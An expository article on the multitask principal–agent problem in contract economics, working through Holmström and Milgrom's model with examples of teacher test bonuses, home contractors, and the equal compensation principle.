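# The multitask principal–agent problem: how rewarding measured tasks draws effort from unmeasured ones

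## The delegation problem with several tasks

In the multitask principal–agent problem, part of the economics of contracts, one party pays another to do several things, can measure only some of them, and must decide how strongly to reward those. The usual example is a factory worker on piece rates. The employer can count the pieces but sees much less of how carefully the worker makes each one, and may see nothing of how the worker treats the machine. Because the worker is paid for pieces but not for care or maintenance, a higher piece rate can lead to more pieces of worse quality and a machine that wears out early.

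Holmström and Milgrom gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their best-known conclusion is that a weak bonus, or none, can be the best contract even when the factory counts output accurately and the worker would respond strongly to a piece rate. This was surprising because in the older theory the agent had only one task.

In that theory, the factory is the principal, who delegates the work and sets the pay. The worker is the agent, who does the work and chooses where effort goes. Effort means anything the principal wants and the agent finds burdensome to give, so the same scheme covers a lawyer and a client, or a chief executive and a board. Effort is hidden, meaning that the principal either cannot watch it or could never prove in court what the agent did. Pay therefore has to depend on a performance measure, a recorded quantity (here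 the number of pieces) equal to some function of effort plus noise. Noise is whatever moves the measure without the agent's doing, like a bad batch of steel or a power cut. Noise matters because most agents are risk averse, meaning that they would accept lower average pay to make it steadier. A large firm can absorb the ups and downs of one worker's output far more easily, so the model treats the principal as indifferent to risk.

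### The benchmark with one task

Suppose for now that the factory cares only about the number of pieces. The worker chooses effort t. The count is x = t + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A unit of effort is worth 1 to the factory, and t units cost the worker c·t²/2, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. Pay is a fixed sum β plus α times the count, where α is the incentive strength, here the piece rate.

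One more unit of effort earns the worker α and costs the worker c·t, so the worker stops where the two are equal, at t = α/c. The noise passes into the worker's pay with variance α²σ². If r stands for the worker's risk aversion, that uncertainty is as bad for the worker as a certain loss of ½·r·α²·σ². Total surplus is the principal's value minus the agent's effort cost and the cost of the risk the agent bears:

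α/c − α²/(2c) − ½·r·α²·σ²

The first term rises in a straight line with α, while the two costs rise with its square. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best incentive strength:

α* = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) derives this standard result in much the same steps. The best rate always lies between 0 and 1. It falls if the agent dislikes risk more or the measure is noisier. It also falls if c is larger, because effort then responds less to money.

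Suppose, for illustration, that c = 0.01, r = 0.25 and σ² = 400, so that luck typically moves the count by about 20 pieces either way. Then r·c·σ² = 1 and the best piece rate is one half.

| Piece rate α | Effort, and its value to the factory | Effort cost | Risk cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 32 | 32 | 16 |
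| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A worker on the full rate makes twice as many pieces as a worker on the half rate, but fatigue and worry offset the whole value of the pieces. If better measurement means that luck moves the count by only 10 pieces, the variance drops to 100, the best rate rises to 0.8 and the surplus rises to 40. With no noise, or with an agent who does not mind risk, the best rate is 1 and the surplus is 50. For such an agent, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes a simple solution, a franchise, in which the agent pays a fixed fee, keeps everything the work brings in, and so weighs costs against benefits as an owner would.

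The fixed sum β does not appear in the formula for total surplus because it only transfers money between the factory and the worker and does not affect the worker's choice of effort. At a piece rate of one half, the worker in the example expects 25 in piece-rate pay and bears 25 in effort and risk costs, so the worker's net gain is exactly β. If the worker's next best job is worth 10, the factory can set β at 10 and keep 15. If the worker can negotiate 20, the factory keeps 5. In both cases the surplus is 25 and the best piece rate is one half, so economists can discuss incentive strength without first asking who has more bargaining power.

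This convenience depends on the assumption that people's dislike of a given gamble does not change as they grow richer or poorer. It also requires that both sides can afford the fixed sum, so the model does not cover a franchisee who cannot raise the fee.

### Why the pay rule is a straight line

So far pay has been a straight-line function of the count, without justification. In the one-task model as it stands, a straight line is not the best contract. The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that the principal can do better with a steady wage and a severe penalty for results below some very low cutoff. When noise follows the bell curve, a result far down in the lower tail is very strong evidence of slacking. A diligent worker almost never lands there, so the penalty motivates effort while adding little risk for the worker. By lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, the principal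 can get as close as it likes to full effort with full insurance.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls the example extremely unrealistic and recounts how it led him and Milgrom to look for what the model had left out. Their answer was that real agents adjust as they go. For example, a salesperson who earns a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly quota, and reaches it on the 20th, has no reason to sell more until the next month. A colleague who is hopelessly short on the 20th has no reason to sell more either, and may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month. A plain commission avoids this problem because each sale earns the same whenever it comes.

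Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved this formally. Their agent controls the average rate at which a randomly fluctuating total grows, and can change that rate at any moment after seeing the results so far. With the preferences described above, the best contract is a straight-line function of the final total, and the agent keeps effort constant throughout. The simple model, in which the agent chooses effort once and the principal may use only straight-line pay, gives the same solution. The 1991 paper describes these two unrealistic simplifications as "exactly offsetting".

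Gibbons thinks that the theorem's assumptions are quite strong and that its main contribution is the warning about gaming. One of his cases is the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady earnings growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm.

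Gibbons seems right about this, since fairly small changes to the set-up undo the result. In *Randomization in dynamic principal-agent problems*, Müller finds that if the agent can revise effort only at intervals, however short, a random spot check with a step-shaped reward gets arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome. Georgiadis (2022) reviews the field in *Contracting with Moral Hazard* and lists some models that favour linear pay and others that favour lump-sum bonuses, depending on how the agent can affect the spread of results as well as their average.

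A separate argument for linear contracts does not need the 1987 assumptions. Carroll (2012), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows only some of the things the agent could do, judges each contract by its worst case, and cannot pay the agent less than zero. Under broad conditions the best contract is again linear, because only a fixed share ties the principal's income to the agent's no matter what the agent can do. Holmström and Milgrom had suspected that this kind of robustness explained why linear pay is popular, but had conceded that their own model did not make the point well.

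Straight-line pay is therefore a reasonable working assumption for piece rates and commissions over a month or a quarter, perhaps a year, the range Holmström and Milgrom had in mind. It leaves out targets, caps, promotions and the threat of dismissal. For schemes that depend on those, the formulas are a guide only to the direction of effects.

### The puzzle of the fixed wage

As long as the noise is finite, the one-task formula gives a piece rate above zero, and the rate should be close to 1 when the measure is good. Yet Holmström observes that most employees are on fixed pay.

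Workers do respond to incentives, so a lack of response cannot explain this. The Royal Swedish Academy cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company where output per worker rose by 44 percent after a move from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the increase came from the average worker responding to the new incentives, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, Bruce Shearer found gains of more than 20 percent.

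Assuming more noise does not help much either. For the best piece rate in the example to fall to 0.05, with everything else the same, luck would have to move the count by about 87 pieces either way, in a job where a worker on the full rate makes 100. Luck may matter that much in some jobs, but it is hard to believe that it does in most salaried ones.

In their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom looked for the explanation in the agent's other tasks. Fitting windscreens is narrow work and easy to check, but as Gibbons remarks, not all jobs are like that. When an agent has several tasks, pay affects how they divide their effort as well as how hard they work. If the tasks compete for time, rewarding one reduces effort on the others, which economists call effort substitution. Holmström and Milgrom's leading example was the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test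 scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Both can be right, but the one-task model includes only the effect that supporters expected.

When there are several tasks, the principal can control incentives by grouping them into jobs in different ways, as well as through pay. A factory that hires a mechanic to look after the machines can pay its machine operators a high piece rate with less risk to the equipment. A school could in principle have different teachers for basic skills and for higher-order thinking.

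### Where the idea came from

Managers knew about this problem well before economists had a model of it. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, collected cases from politics, medicine, universities and business. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayment but not overpayment, so new staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blamed such failures partly on managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards, and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others.

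Economic theory had little to add at the time. Gibbons admits with some embarrassment that "the classic agency model cannot even express Kerr's title". In that model, output represents everything the principal wants except lower wages, so what the principal rewards (A) cannot differ from what the principal hopes for (B). The 1991 paper made this distinction, and George Baker was working at the same time on a model in which effort can raise the measure without raising the principal's value.

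Holmström had encountered the problem himself in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He collected data from factories for a planning model to advise top management on investment, and the people supplying the data wanted to know which numbers would get their factory the money. He proposed market-like prices for investment funds inside the firm, an idea he now regards as misguided. In 2016 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart for their work on contract theory. *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), the prize committee's account for general readers, credits the multitask model with changing how economists think about pay schemes and job design.

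### What a designer has to list first

To use the one-task formula, a designer needs r, c and σ². For a real job, the designer must first list the tasks, including those that nobody has thought of paying for. Kerr advises finding out first what the present system rewards, and he expects the answer to surprise most managers. The designer then needs a value for each task, which is how much the principal gains from a little more effort on it. In the factory, these values are the price of another piece, the cost of a returned one, and the years that maintenance adds to the machine's life.

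The next step is to identify which recorded quantities respond to each task and how noisy they are. Some tasks will have no measure at all, which the model treats as a measure with infinite variance.

The hardest entry is how the tasks interact in the agent's cost. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers it. Checking a piece while making it may take little extra attention, whereas stopping the machine to clean it uses time that could have gone into output. If the tasks do not interact and their noise is unrelated, the designer can set each rate separately by the one-task formula, with the value of that task replacing the 1 in the numerator. When a worker has eight hours to divide between production and maintenance, the tasks do interact, and the best piece rate depends on the maintenance too.

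## Setting the strength of a bonus when tasks compete for effort

In Holmström and Milgrom's leading example, a teacher has to teach pupils both basic skills and how to think for themselves. A standardized test gives a noisy measure of how well pupils have learned the first, but the school has no measure of the second. Suppose the school is considering a bonus based on the test and wants to know how large to make it.

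The teacher puts effort t1 into basic skills and t2 into higher-order thinking ("thinking skills"). The test result is x = t1 + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² as before, and pay is a fixed sum plus α times x. The teacher's effort cost is C(t1, t2), and the teaching is worth B(t1, t2) to the school. Subscripts on C and B stand for rates of change. C1 is the cost to the teacher of a little more effort on basic skills, B2 is the value to the school of a little more effort on thinking skills, and C12 is how much effort on one task adds to the marginal cost of the other.

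The model also needs an assumption about unpaid work. One-task models usually assume that agents do nothing without a bonus, which is harmless because the amount of work an agent would do anyway doesn't affect the best rate. Holmström and Milgrom instead assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without any financial reward, since people can enjoy their work up to a point. In the model, the teacher's cost of effort is therefore lowest at some positive amount of each kind of teaching. This assumption matters a good deal with two tasks, because a bonus on the test can do harm by reducing the unpaid teaching of thinking skills.

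### How the teacher responds to a bonus

One more unit of effort on basic skills earns the teacher α and costs C1. One more unit on thinking skills earns nothing and costs C2. The teacher adjusts both until there is nothing to gain from a change:

α = C1 and 0 = C2

Now let the school raise the rate by a small amount Δα. Both conditions must hold after the rise as well, so the changes in effort satisfy

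C11·Δt1 + C12·Δt2 = Δα

C12·Δt1 + C22·Δt2 = 0

From the lower equation, Δt2 = −(C12/C22)·Δt1. Putting this into the upper one gives Δt1 = Δα / (C11 − C12²/C22).

The ratio C12/C22 is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If the tasks are substitutes, perhaps because an afternoon of drilling leaves the teacher too tired to run a debate, C12 is positive and the bonus reduces t2. If they are complements, perhaps because preparing a careful lesson on fractions also suggests good questions to ask about them, C12 is negative and the bonus raises t2 even though it does not reward that effort directly.

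### The best rate

Total surplus is B − C − ½·r·α²·σ². The small rise in α changes it by

(B1 − C1)·Δt1 + (B2 − C2)·Δt2 − r·σ²·α·Δα

At the best rate this change is zero. Replacing C1 with α, C2 with 0, and the two effort changes with the expressions above gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the net value of one more unit of effort on basic skills. The school gains B1 but loses C12/C22 units of effort on thinking skills, each worth B2. If the tasks are complements, C12 is negative, so the school gains on both.

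The denominator accounts for risk. The larger the expression C11 − C12²/C22, the less effort on basic skills rises when the rate goes up. This expression takes the place of c in the one-task formula, so the best rate is lower when it is large. If C12 is zero, the formula reduces to the one-task result, B1/(1 + r·σ²·C11).

The denominator is always positive, so risk and noise can bring the best rate closer to zero but cannot change its sign. The numerator determines whether the school should reward test results at all.

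The formula holds only where the teacher puts some effort into both tasks. Holmström and Milgrom point out that starting an activity has a fixed cost. Suppose the teacher dislikes a task so much that even the first minute has a marginal cost of 0.4. The teacher will then do no work on it at a rate below 0.4, and a rate of 0.4 imposes a risk cost of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08 (if r·σ² = 1) before the teacher has done anything useful. The school may do better to pay no bonus for the task and accept that nobody will do it.

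### A worked example

Let C11 = C22 = 1, B1 = B2 = 1 and r·σ² = 1. A unit of effort is ten hours a week, and a teacher on a fixed wage chooses to spend one unit on each kind of teaching. A cost function with these properties is

C = ½(t1 − 1)² + ½(t2 − 1)² + C12·(t1 − 1)(t2 − 1)

Under a fixed wage, the value of the teaching is 2 and the cost is zero, so total surplus is 2. The table gives the best rate for three values of C12.

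| How the tasks interact | Best rate α | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills | Gain in surplus over a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (C12 = −0.5) | 0.86 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 0.86 |
| Independent (C12 = 0) | 0.50 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 0.25 |
| Substitutes (C12 = 0.5) | 0.29 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 0.10 |

The best rate is three times as high in the top row as in the bottom one, even though the test's accuracy, the teacher's risk aversion, and the value of basic skills to the school are the same in every row.

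Now suppose that the tasks are substitutes and the designer ignores thinking skills. The designer runs a trial, sees how much basic-skills teaching responds to the bonus, and applies the formula with B2 = 0. This gives a rate of 0.57, twice the best rate. The teacher now spends 17.6 hours on basic skills and 6.2 on thinking skills. Compared with a fixed wage, the school gains 0.76 on basic skills and loses 0.38 on thinking skills. The teacher's extra effort cost (0.22) and the cost of risk (0.16) cancel out the net gain of 0.38, so total surplus is 2, the same as without the bonus. Test results have improved a great deal, however, so anyone who judges the scheme by them will call it a success.

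The designer's trial was also misleading in another way. Effort on basic skills rises by 1.33 units for each unit of α, but would rise by only 1 if the teacher kept effort on thinking skills constant. A quarter of the response therefore occurs only because the teacher is reducing effort on thinking skills, though in the trial it looks like enthusiasm for the bonus.

The response is also 1.33 with complements, because it depends on C12 only through its square. The designer therefore cannot tell from test results alone whether C12 is 0.5 or −0.5, and so whether the best rate is 0.29 or 0.86. To find out, the designer needs some evidence about t2, even if it is too rough or too expensive to use for pay. A few classroom visits during the trial might be enough.

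If thinking skills matter more to the school, the best rate falls further. With C12 = 0.5, it reaches zero at B2 = 2 and −0.29 at B2 = 3. At that negative rate, the school would deduct pay for good test results, and the teacher would cut time on basic skills to 6.2 hours and raise time on thinking skills to 11.9. This is impractical because a teacher can lower test results without extra effort, for instance by telling pupils to leave the last page blank. Holmström and Milgrom note that where agents can do this, the best feasible rate is zero, even for a valuable task with a perfectly accurate measure. The best rate is also zero, for a different reason, when the teacher cares only about total hours, not how they are divided.

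The example assumes that the test measures only basic skills. Many real measures respond to several tasks at once, or to useless tricks, and choosing among measures is a separate problem.

### The weak evidence on risk

Like the one-task formula, the two-task formula has r·σ² in the denominator, so the bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisier. Studies of actual contracts often fail to find this. Prendergast (2002) collected these studies in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*. Of eleven studies of executives and stock options, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no relation. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger part of the crop where yields or profits were more variable. Franchisees have much stronger incentives than managers of company-owned shops. Of five studies of franchising,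 three found more of it in riskier settings and two found no relation.

Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects how many decisions the principal leaves to the agent. For example, a construction company might have projects in Canada and Armenia. It knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions at headquarters, checks that the project manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it does not know what the manager should do, so it lets the manager decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

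A simple model shows why this pattern should be common. The agent can work on either of two activities, whose returns are drawn from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only the agent knows which return is higher. On average, the better activity returns σ/√π (about 0.56σ) more than one chosen at random. Paying for output gives the agent a reason to choose the better one. Measuring output costs more than watching the agent work, but the gain from a good choice grows with σ, so the principal switches to paying for output once uncertainty is high enough.

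Some of the evidence supports this account. Prendergast cites a 1971 study by C. H. Hanumantha Rao of farmers in Andhra Pradesh. Tobacco was a much riskier crop than rice, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole harvest. Rao's explanation was that rice farmers had few decisions to make when prices changed, fewer than tobacco farmers, because land suitable for rice was typically unsuitable for anything else. Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study of franchising found that risk made companies more likely to franchise, but found no statistically significant relation between risk and the royalty rate franchisees paid.

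In the formula, σ² is the luck in a performance measure when the agent's job stays the same. These studies also measure something broader, mostly the variability of profits, share prices or harvests, and firms change people's jobs in response to that variability. Corgnet and Hernán-González, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, held the job constant in a laboratory workplace. As the theory predicts, the people who played principals raised fixed pay and cut performance pay when the link between effort and output was noisier. However, the agents produced substantially more in the noisy condition despite the weaker incentives, which the formula cannot explain.

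The multitask result does not depend on the risk term, which is the least secure part of the formula. If r is zero in the example with substitutes, the best rate is 0.5, whereas the one-task formula would give 1. With B2 = 3, the rate is still negative. The school also cannot use the franchise that solves the one-task problem when the agent does not mind risk, because it has no way to transfer the value of a pupil's curiosity to the teacher.

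Holmström and Milgrom add that the risk term r·σ² can have a different meaning. Suppose the teacher can add m points to the test results without teaching anything, at a personal cost of m²/(2g), where a larger g means that faking is easier. The teacher fakes until the marginal cost m/g equals the bonus rate α, so m = g·α and the wasted cost is ½·g·α². This has the same form as the earlier cost of risk, with g in place of r·σ², so the same formula gives the best rate. Prendergast's paper contains a one-task version with the same structure, in which a risk-neutral agent can distort the accounts.

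Holmström and Milgrom had a real case of such faking, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 1989. A ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given pupils the answers to the statewide basic-skills test to improve her performance rating. Holmström's Nobel lecture cites a far larger case in Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools. A designer who doubts that teachers mind risk very much should therefore keep the term and ask how easily teachers can inflate the measure.

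Faking may also explain some of the mixed evidence. If it is easier in uncertain settings, incentives should again be weaker there. Prendergast gives the example of a surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates. Colleagues would notice if the surgeon avoided difficult appendectomies, but experimental surgery has few standards for judging a refusal to operate. Prendergast therefore expects strong incentives in uncertain settings only where output is easy to measure well, as with harvests and shop sales.

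The two theories differ on complex jobs. Multitask theory predicts weaker bonuses because complex jobs contain more tasks that nobody can measure. In Prendergast's model, complexity strengthens the case for paying for output because the principal is less likely to know what the agent should be doing. Which effect is larger depends on whether the job has a good overall measure. Teaching has no measure comparable to a shop's profit, so the multitask prediction seems safer for teachers.

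### Several measured tasks

Suppose that the school finds a way to assess thinking skills, perhaps by having outsiders mark essays. It can now set a rate for each task. For any number of tasks, each with its own measure, Holmström and Milgrom's general formula is

α = (I + r·[Cij]·Σ)⁻¹·B′

Here α is the list of rates and B′ is the list of marginal values B1, B2 and so on. [Cij] is the table of second derivatives of the agent's cost, with C11 and C22 on the diagonal and C12 off it. Σ is the table of noise variances, on the diagonal, and covariances, off it, and I is the identity matrix. As before, the agent chooses efforts so that the marginal cost of each task equals its rate. Efforts therefore respond to the rates through the inverse of [Cij], and the principal weighs the value of that response against the cost of risk.

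For two tasks with unrelated noise, the formula is shorthand for a pair of equations:

B1 = α1 + r·(C11·σ1²·α1 + C12·σ2²·α2)

B2 = α2 + r·(C12·σ1²·α1 + C22·σ2²·α2)

Unless C12 is zero, the school has to solve them together. In the next table, the tasks are substitutes with C12 = 0.5, the basic-skills test is the same as before, and only the accuracy of the essay marks changes.

| Noise in the essay marks (r·σ2²) | Rate on basic skills | Rate on thinking skills |
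|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect measure) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| No usable measure | 0.29 | 0 |

As the essay marks get worse, the bonus rate on thinking skills falls. The rate on basic skills also falls, from 0.50 to 0.29, even though the test is no worse. A school that wants to pay more for basic skills may therefore do better to spend money on improving the essay marks than on improving the test.

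The table also shows two ways to encourage a task. The school can reward thinking skills directly, or it can pay less for basic skills so that they draw less effort away. When the essay marks are accurate, the school relies mostly on the direct reward. As the marks get noisier, it has to rely more on keeping the rate for basic skills low, and with no measure of thinking skills at all, that is the only method left.

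Holmström's lecture explains why it is worth limiting the bonus even for a task that can be measured perfectly. His agent sells goods, which the firm can count exactly, and also looks after the firm's reputation, which it can judge only from patchy customer feedback. If the firm pays the agent the full value of each sale, the agent sells the ideal amount, so a slightly lower commission costs the firm almost nothing in lost sales. The agent also gives up less commission when spending time on reputation. The firm can then get the same care for its reputation with a smaller and less risky bonus on feedback, or more care with the same bonus.

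Holmström and Milgrom see this as a case of a general rule in economics, that when one price is wrong, it usually helps to adjust the others. They borrow an example from Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz. People with fire insurance do too little to prevent fires, and a government that cannot observe their carelessness can still subsidize fire extinguishers.

The formula includes C12 but not the corresponding term for value, B12. Curious pupils may well learn basic skills faster, so that each kind of teaching makes the other more valuable, but this complementarity affects the best rates only by changing B1 and B2. The designer has to estimate these marginal values at the efforts the scheme will produce, which may be quite different from the efforts teachers choose today.

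### Whether a straight line costs too much

All these rates assume a straight-line contract. A school that knew exactly how luck affects results could probably design a better contract, but the case for a straight line is stronger when the school knows less.

Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows the average result of each combination of efforts but not how results scatter around that average. The principal judges a contract by its payoff under the least favourable scatter. Zuo proves that, for any number of tasks, some linear contract does at least as well by this standard as any given contract. Zuo's principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas Carroll's does not.

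Suppose there is only one task, results run from 0 to 100, and a teacher gets 10 for any result of 60 or more. The scatter might make every result either 0 or 100. An average of 50 then gives a 50 percent chance of the bonus, an average of 70 gives a 70 percent chance, and the target scheme has the same effect as a linear scheme that pays 0.1 per point. The linear scheme has that effect under any scatter, because its expected payment depends only on the average. The target scheme's worst case can therefore be no better than the linear scheme's.

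With several tasks, there is no such pair of extreme results. Zuo instead finds a flat surface that lies on or above the original pay schedule and touches it at certain results. He chooses the surface so that the agent's best response is an effort whose average result is a mixture of exactly those results. If only those results can occur, the original contract and the flat one cost the same and lead to the same effort.

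Zuo also calculates how far the best linear contract falls short of the ideal in which the principal could dictate effort. If doubling all efforts multiplies the agent's cost by four and the principal's value by about 1.4 (the square root of two), the principal gets about 79 percent of the ideal payoff. If value instead grows almost in proportion to effort, the share drops towards one half. No contract can beat the ideal, so using a linear contract loses at most 21 percent of the ideal payoff in the first case and about half in the second. The limit on the loss is therefore reassuring only when returns to effort diminish quickly.

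Zuo's model assumes that every task has its own measure, that the agent's pay can never be negative, and that the agent's cost is lowest at zero effort. The school in the leading example has no measure of thinking skills and depends on effort that teachers give without reward, so the theorem does not settle the teacher's case. The result applies much more directly to a job in which each task leaves some record, such as sales and customer feedback.

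A designer who prefers a curved scheme will seldom find a formula for it. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) offer a numerical method in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*. It reproduced the known answers in the linear models, including one with several tasks that do not interact. With non-linear signals, it generally came close to the best payoffs. However, it often produced a different contract from the one the researchers found by exhaustive search, because several contracts can be equally good.

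### Bonuses that change over time

The formulas give one rate for the whole contract. With a single task, they can also work for a long project if the rate changes with the value of the work. In the model of *Optimal Project Management* (2026), the best incentive at each stage is exactly the static linear one, calculated from the value of further progress at that stage.

When one of two activities has lasting effects, the timing of effort also matters. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies an investor who funds an entrepreneur to solve a problem. The entrepreneur can keep working on existing approaches or try new ones. Each new approach costs the entrepreneur c and has a probability ν of being workable. The investor cannot see how the entrepreneur divides effort and can only offer a share of the value of success. Wu believes this is the first dynamic version of Holmström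 and Milgrom's problem.

The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of new approaches but gets only part of the reward, and so tries too few of them. If both sides know how hard the problem is, the investor does best to give the entrepreneur a large share at first and reduce it over time. The large initial share encourages early exploration, which is useful because an approach opened early raises the chance of success from then on. The share falls towards c/ν, the lowest at which a new approach is worth trying. With c = 0.5 and ν = 0.85, that is about 0.59. In the classic dynamic models, where the agent decides only how hard to work, the best contracts instead shift rewards towards later periods.

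If nobody knows how hard the problem is, each month without success makes both sides more pessimistic, and the investor may have to raise the entrepreneur's share to keep the entrepreneur exploring. In one of Wu's simulations, the share falls, then rises, then falls again. The analysis leaves out some common arrangements, such as deadlines.

Wu's entrepreneur differs from the teacher because success depends on both activities. A larger share therefore draws effort towards the neglected activity, whereas a larger test bonus draws effort away from it when the tasks are substitutes. But the point about lasting effects applies to the teacher too. If a pupil who learns to think at ten learns everything more easily at fifteen, the school has to include those later years in B2, or it will set the test bonus too high.

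## When the best bonus is zero

The formula for the teacher's bonus allows drilling fractions and running a debate to be different kinds of effort, so that the more the teacher replaces one with the other, the harder further replacement becomes. Some agents care only about their total hours of work. Holmström and Milgrom use this simpler assumption in many of their applications, and under it the best bonus on a well-measured task can be exactly zero.

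### The equal compensation principle

Suppose that the agent's cost depends only on total effort, C(t1 + t2), and that the principal pays α1 per unit of effort on the first task and α2 on the second. The agent chooses efforts to maximize

α1·t1 + α2·t2 − C(t1 + t2)

One more unit of effort adds the same amount, C′(t1 + t2), to the agent's cost whichever task it goes to. An agent who works on both tasks must therefore earn that amount on each:

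α1 = C′(t1 + t2) = α2

If the first task's hourly pay, α1, were even one cent higher than the second's, α2, the agent could move an hour from the second task to the first and earn α1 − α2 more without working longer. The same would be true of every further hour, so the agent would drop the second task. This is the equal compensation principle: if effort can move freely between two tasks, the agent works on both only when both pay the same at the margin.

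If the principal has no measure of the second task, α2 is zero. A principal who needs both tasks must also set α1 to zero, however accurate the first measure is. The teacher's formula gives the same result. Each hour spent on one task is taken from the other, so C12/C22 is 1 and the numerator becomes B1 − B2, which is zero when the agent divides the hours in the best way.

### The home contractor

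Holmström and Milgrom apply the principle to home remodelling. Few remodelling contracts reward the contractor for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household, and the completion date is easy to check.

Let t1 be the contractor's effort on punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with some noise. Let t2 be effort on care, which includes attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice, and which the homeowner cannot measure. (The 1991 paper numbers the two tasks the other way round.) Besides a cost that depends only on total hours, the result needs two main assumptions:

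- **Willing hours.** Like the teacher, the contractor does some work without a bonus. On a fixed wage the contractor works T hours, at which the marginal cost of work is zero, and, having no preference about how to divide them, divides them as the homeowner asks.
- **Essential care.** More of either task makes the job more valuable, but a job done with no care at all is worth nothing, however punctual it is.

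Proposition 1 of the paper is that the best linear contract is then a fixed wage. The proof compares the cases where α is positive, zero and negative.

With α = 0, the homeowner gets T hours and chooses the best way to divide them. Total surplus is the value of that division minus C(T).

When α is positive, each hour the contractor moves from care to punctuality raises their pay without raising their effort cost, so care falls to zero and the job is worth nothing. The effort cost is at least C(T), because T is the number of hours that minimizes C, and the contractor may also bear a risk cost. The surplus is therefore lower than under a fixed wage.

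If α is negative, the contractor loses pay for being punctual and spends all T hours on care. The homeowner could have asked for the same division of hours under a fixed wage and avoided any risk cost, so a negative rate cannot do better than a fixed wage.

The proof never relies on the risk cost, so the result holds even if the contractor is risk neutral.

Suppose the contractor willingly works 8 hours a day, the day's work is worth 100·√(t1·t2) dollars, and the effort cost is 12.5·(t1 + t2 − 8)². On a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for 4 hours on each task and gets work worth $400 at no effort cost. With a bonus of $10 for each hour spent on punctuality, the contractor works 8.4 hours, all of them on punctuality, and the work is worth nothing. The work would also be worth nothing if the bonus were one cent an hour.

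If the homeowner could measure both tasks perfectly, a rate of $50 on each would lengthen the day to 10 hours and raise the surplus to $450. Being unable to measure care therefore lowers the surplus by $50 a day, and a bonus for punctuality cannot recover any of it.

Commercial construction contracts commonly include bonuses or penalties for timing, while contracts with homeowners usually don't. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardized, which lets buyers specify and monitor its quality. They concede that it could also plausibly arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify a completion clause. Since the difference fits both explanations, a better test would be home projects with a fixed design but hard-to-specify workmanship, where only the multitask explanation predicts that the clause will still be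 missing.

The same reasoning applies inside firms. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. If people split their time between their own projects and teamwork, and nobody can tell how much each person contributed to the team, a bonus for individual projects may draw effort away from teamwork.

### How sudden the fall is

Care collapses suddenly only if the contractor is indifferent between the tasks. If the contractor prefers some variety, an extra hour on punctuality replaces less than a full hour of care. The next table uses the same value of the work and the same 8 willing hours, with risk left out. It varies only C12/C22, the hours of care lost for each hour gained on punctuality, and holds C11 and C22 at 25.

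| Care lost per extra hour of punctuality | Best rate ($) | Surplus at the best rate ($) | Surplus at a rate of $10 ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 441.4 | 417.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 409.7 | 408.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 400.5 | 348.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 400.0 | −2.0 |

The best rate falls gradually to zero as the tasks become closer substitutes, so the zero bonus in Proposition 1 is the limiting case of the weaker incentives in the teacher example. The risk of setting the rate too high grows much faster. At a substitutability of 0.9, the ideal bonus adds 50 cents to the surplus, while a $10 bonus reduces it by $52. A designer who suspects that workers can switch tasks easily, but can't estimate precisely how easily, should probably pay no bonus, because even the ideal one would add so little.

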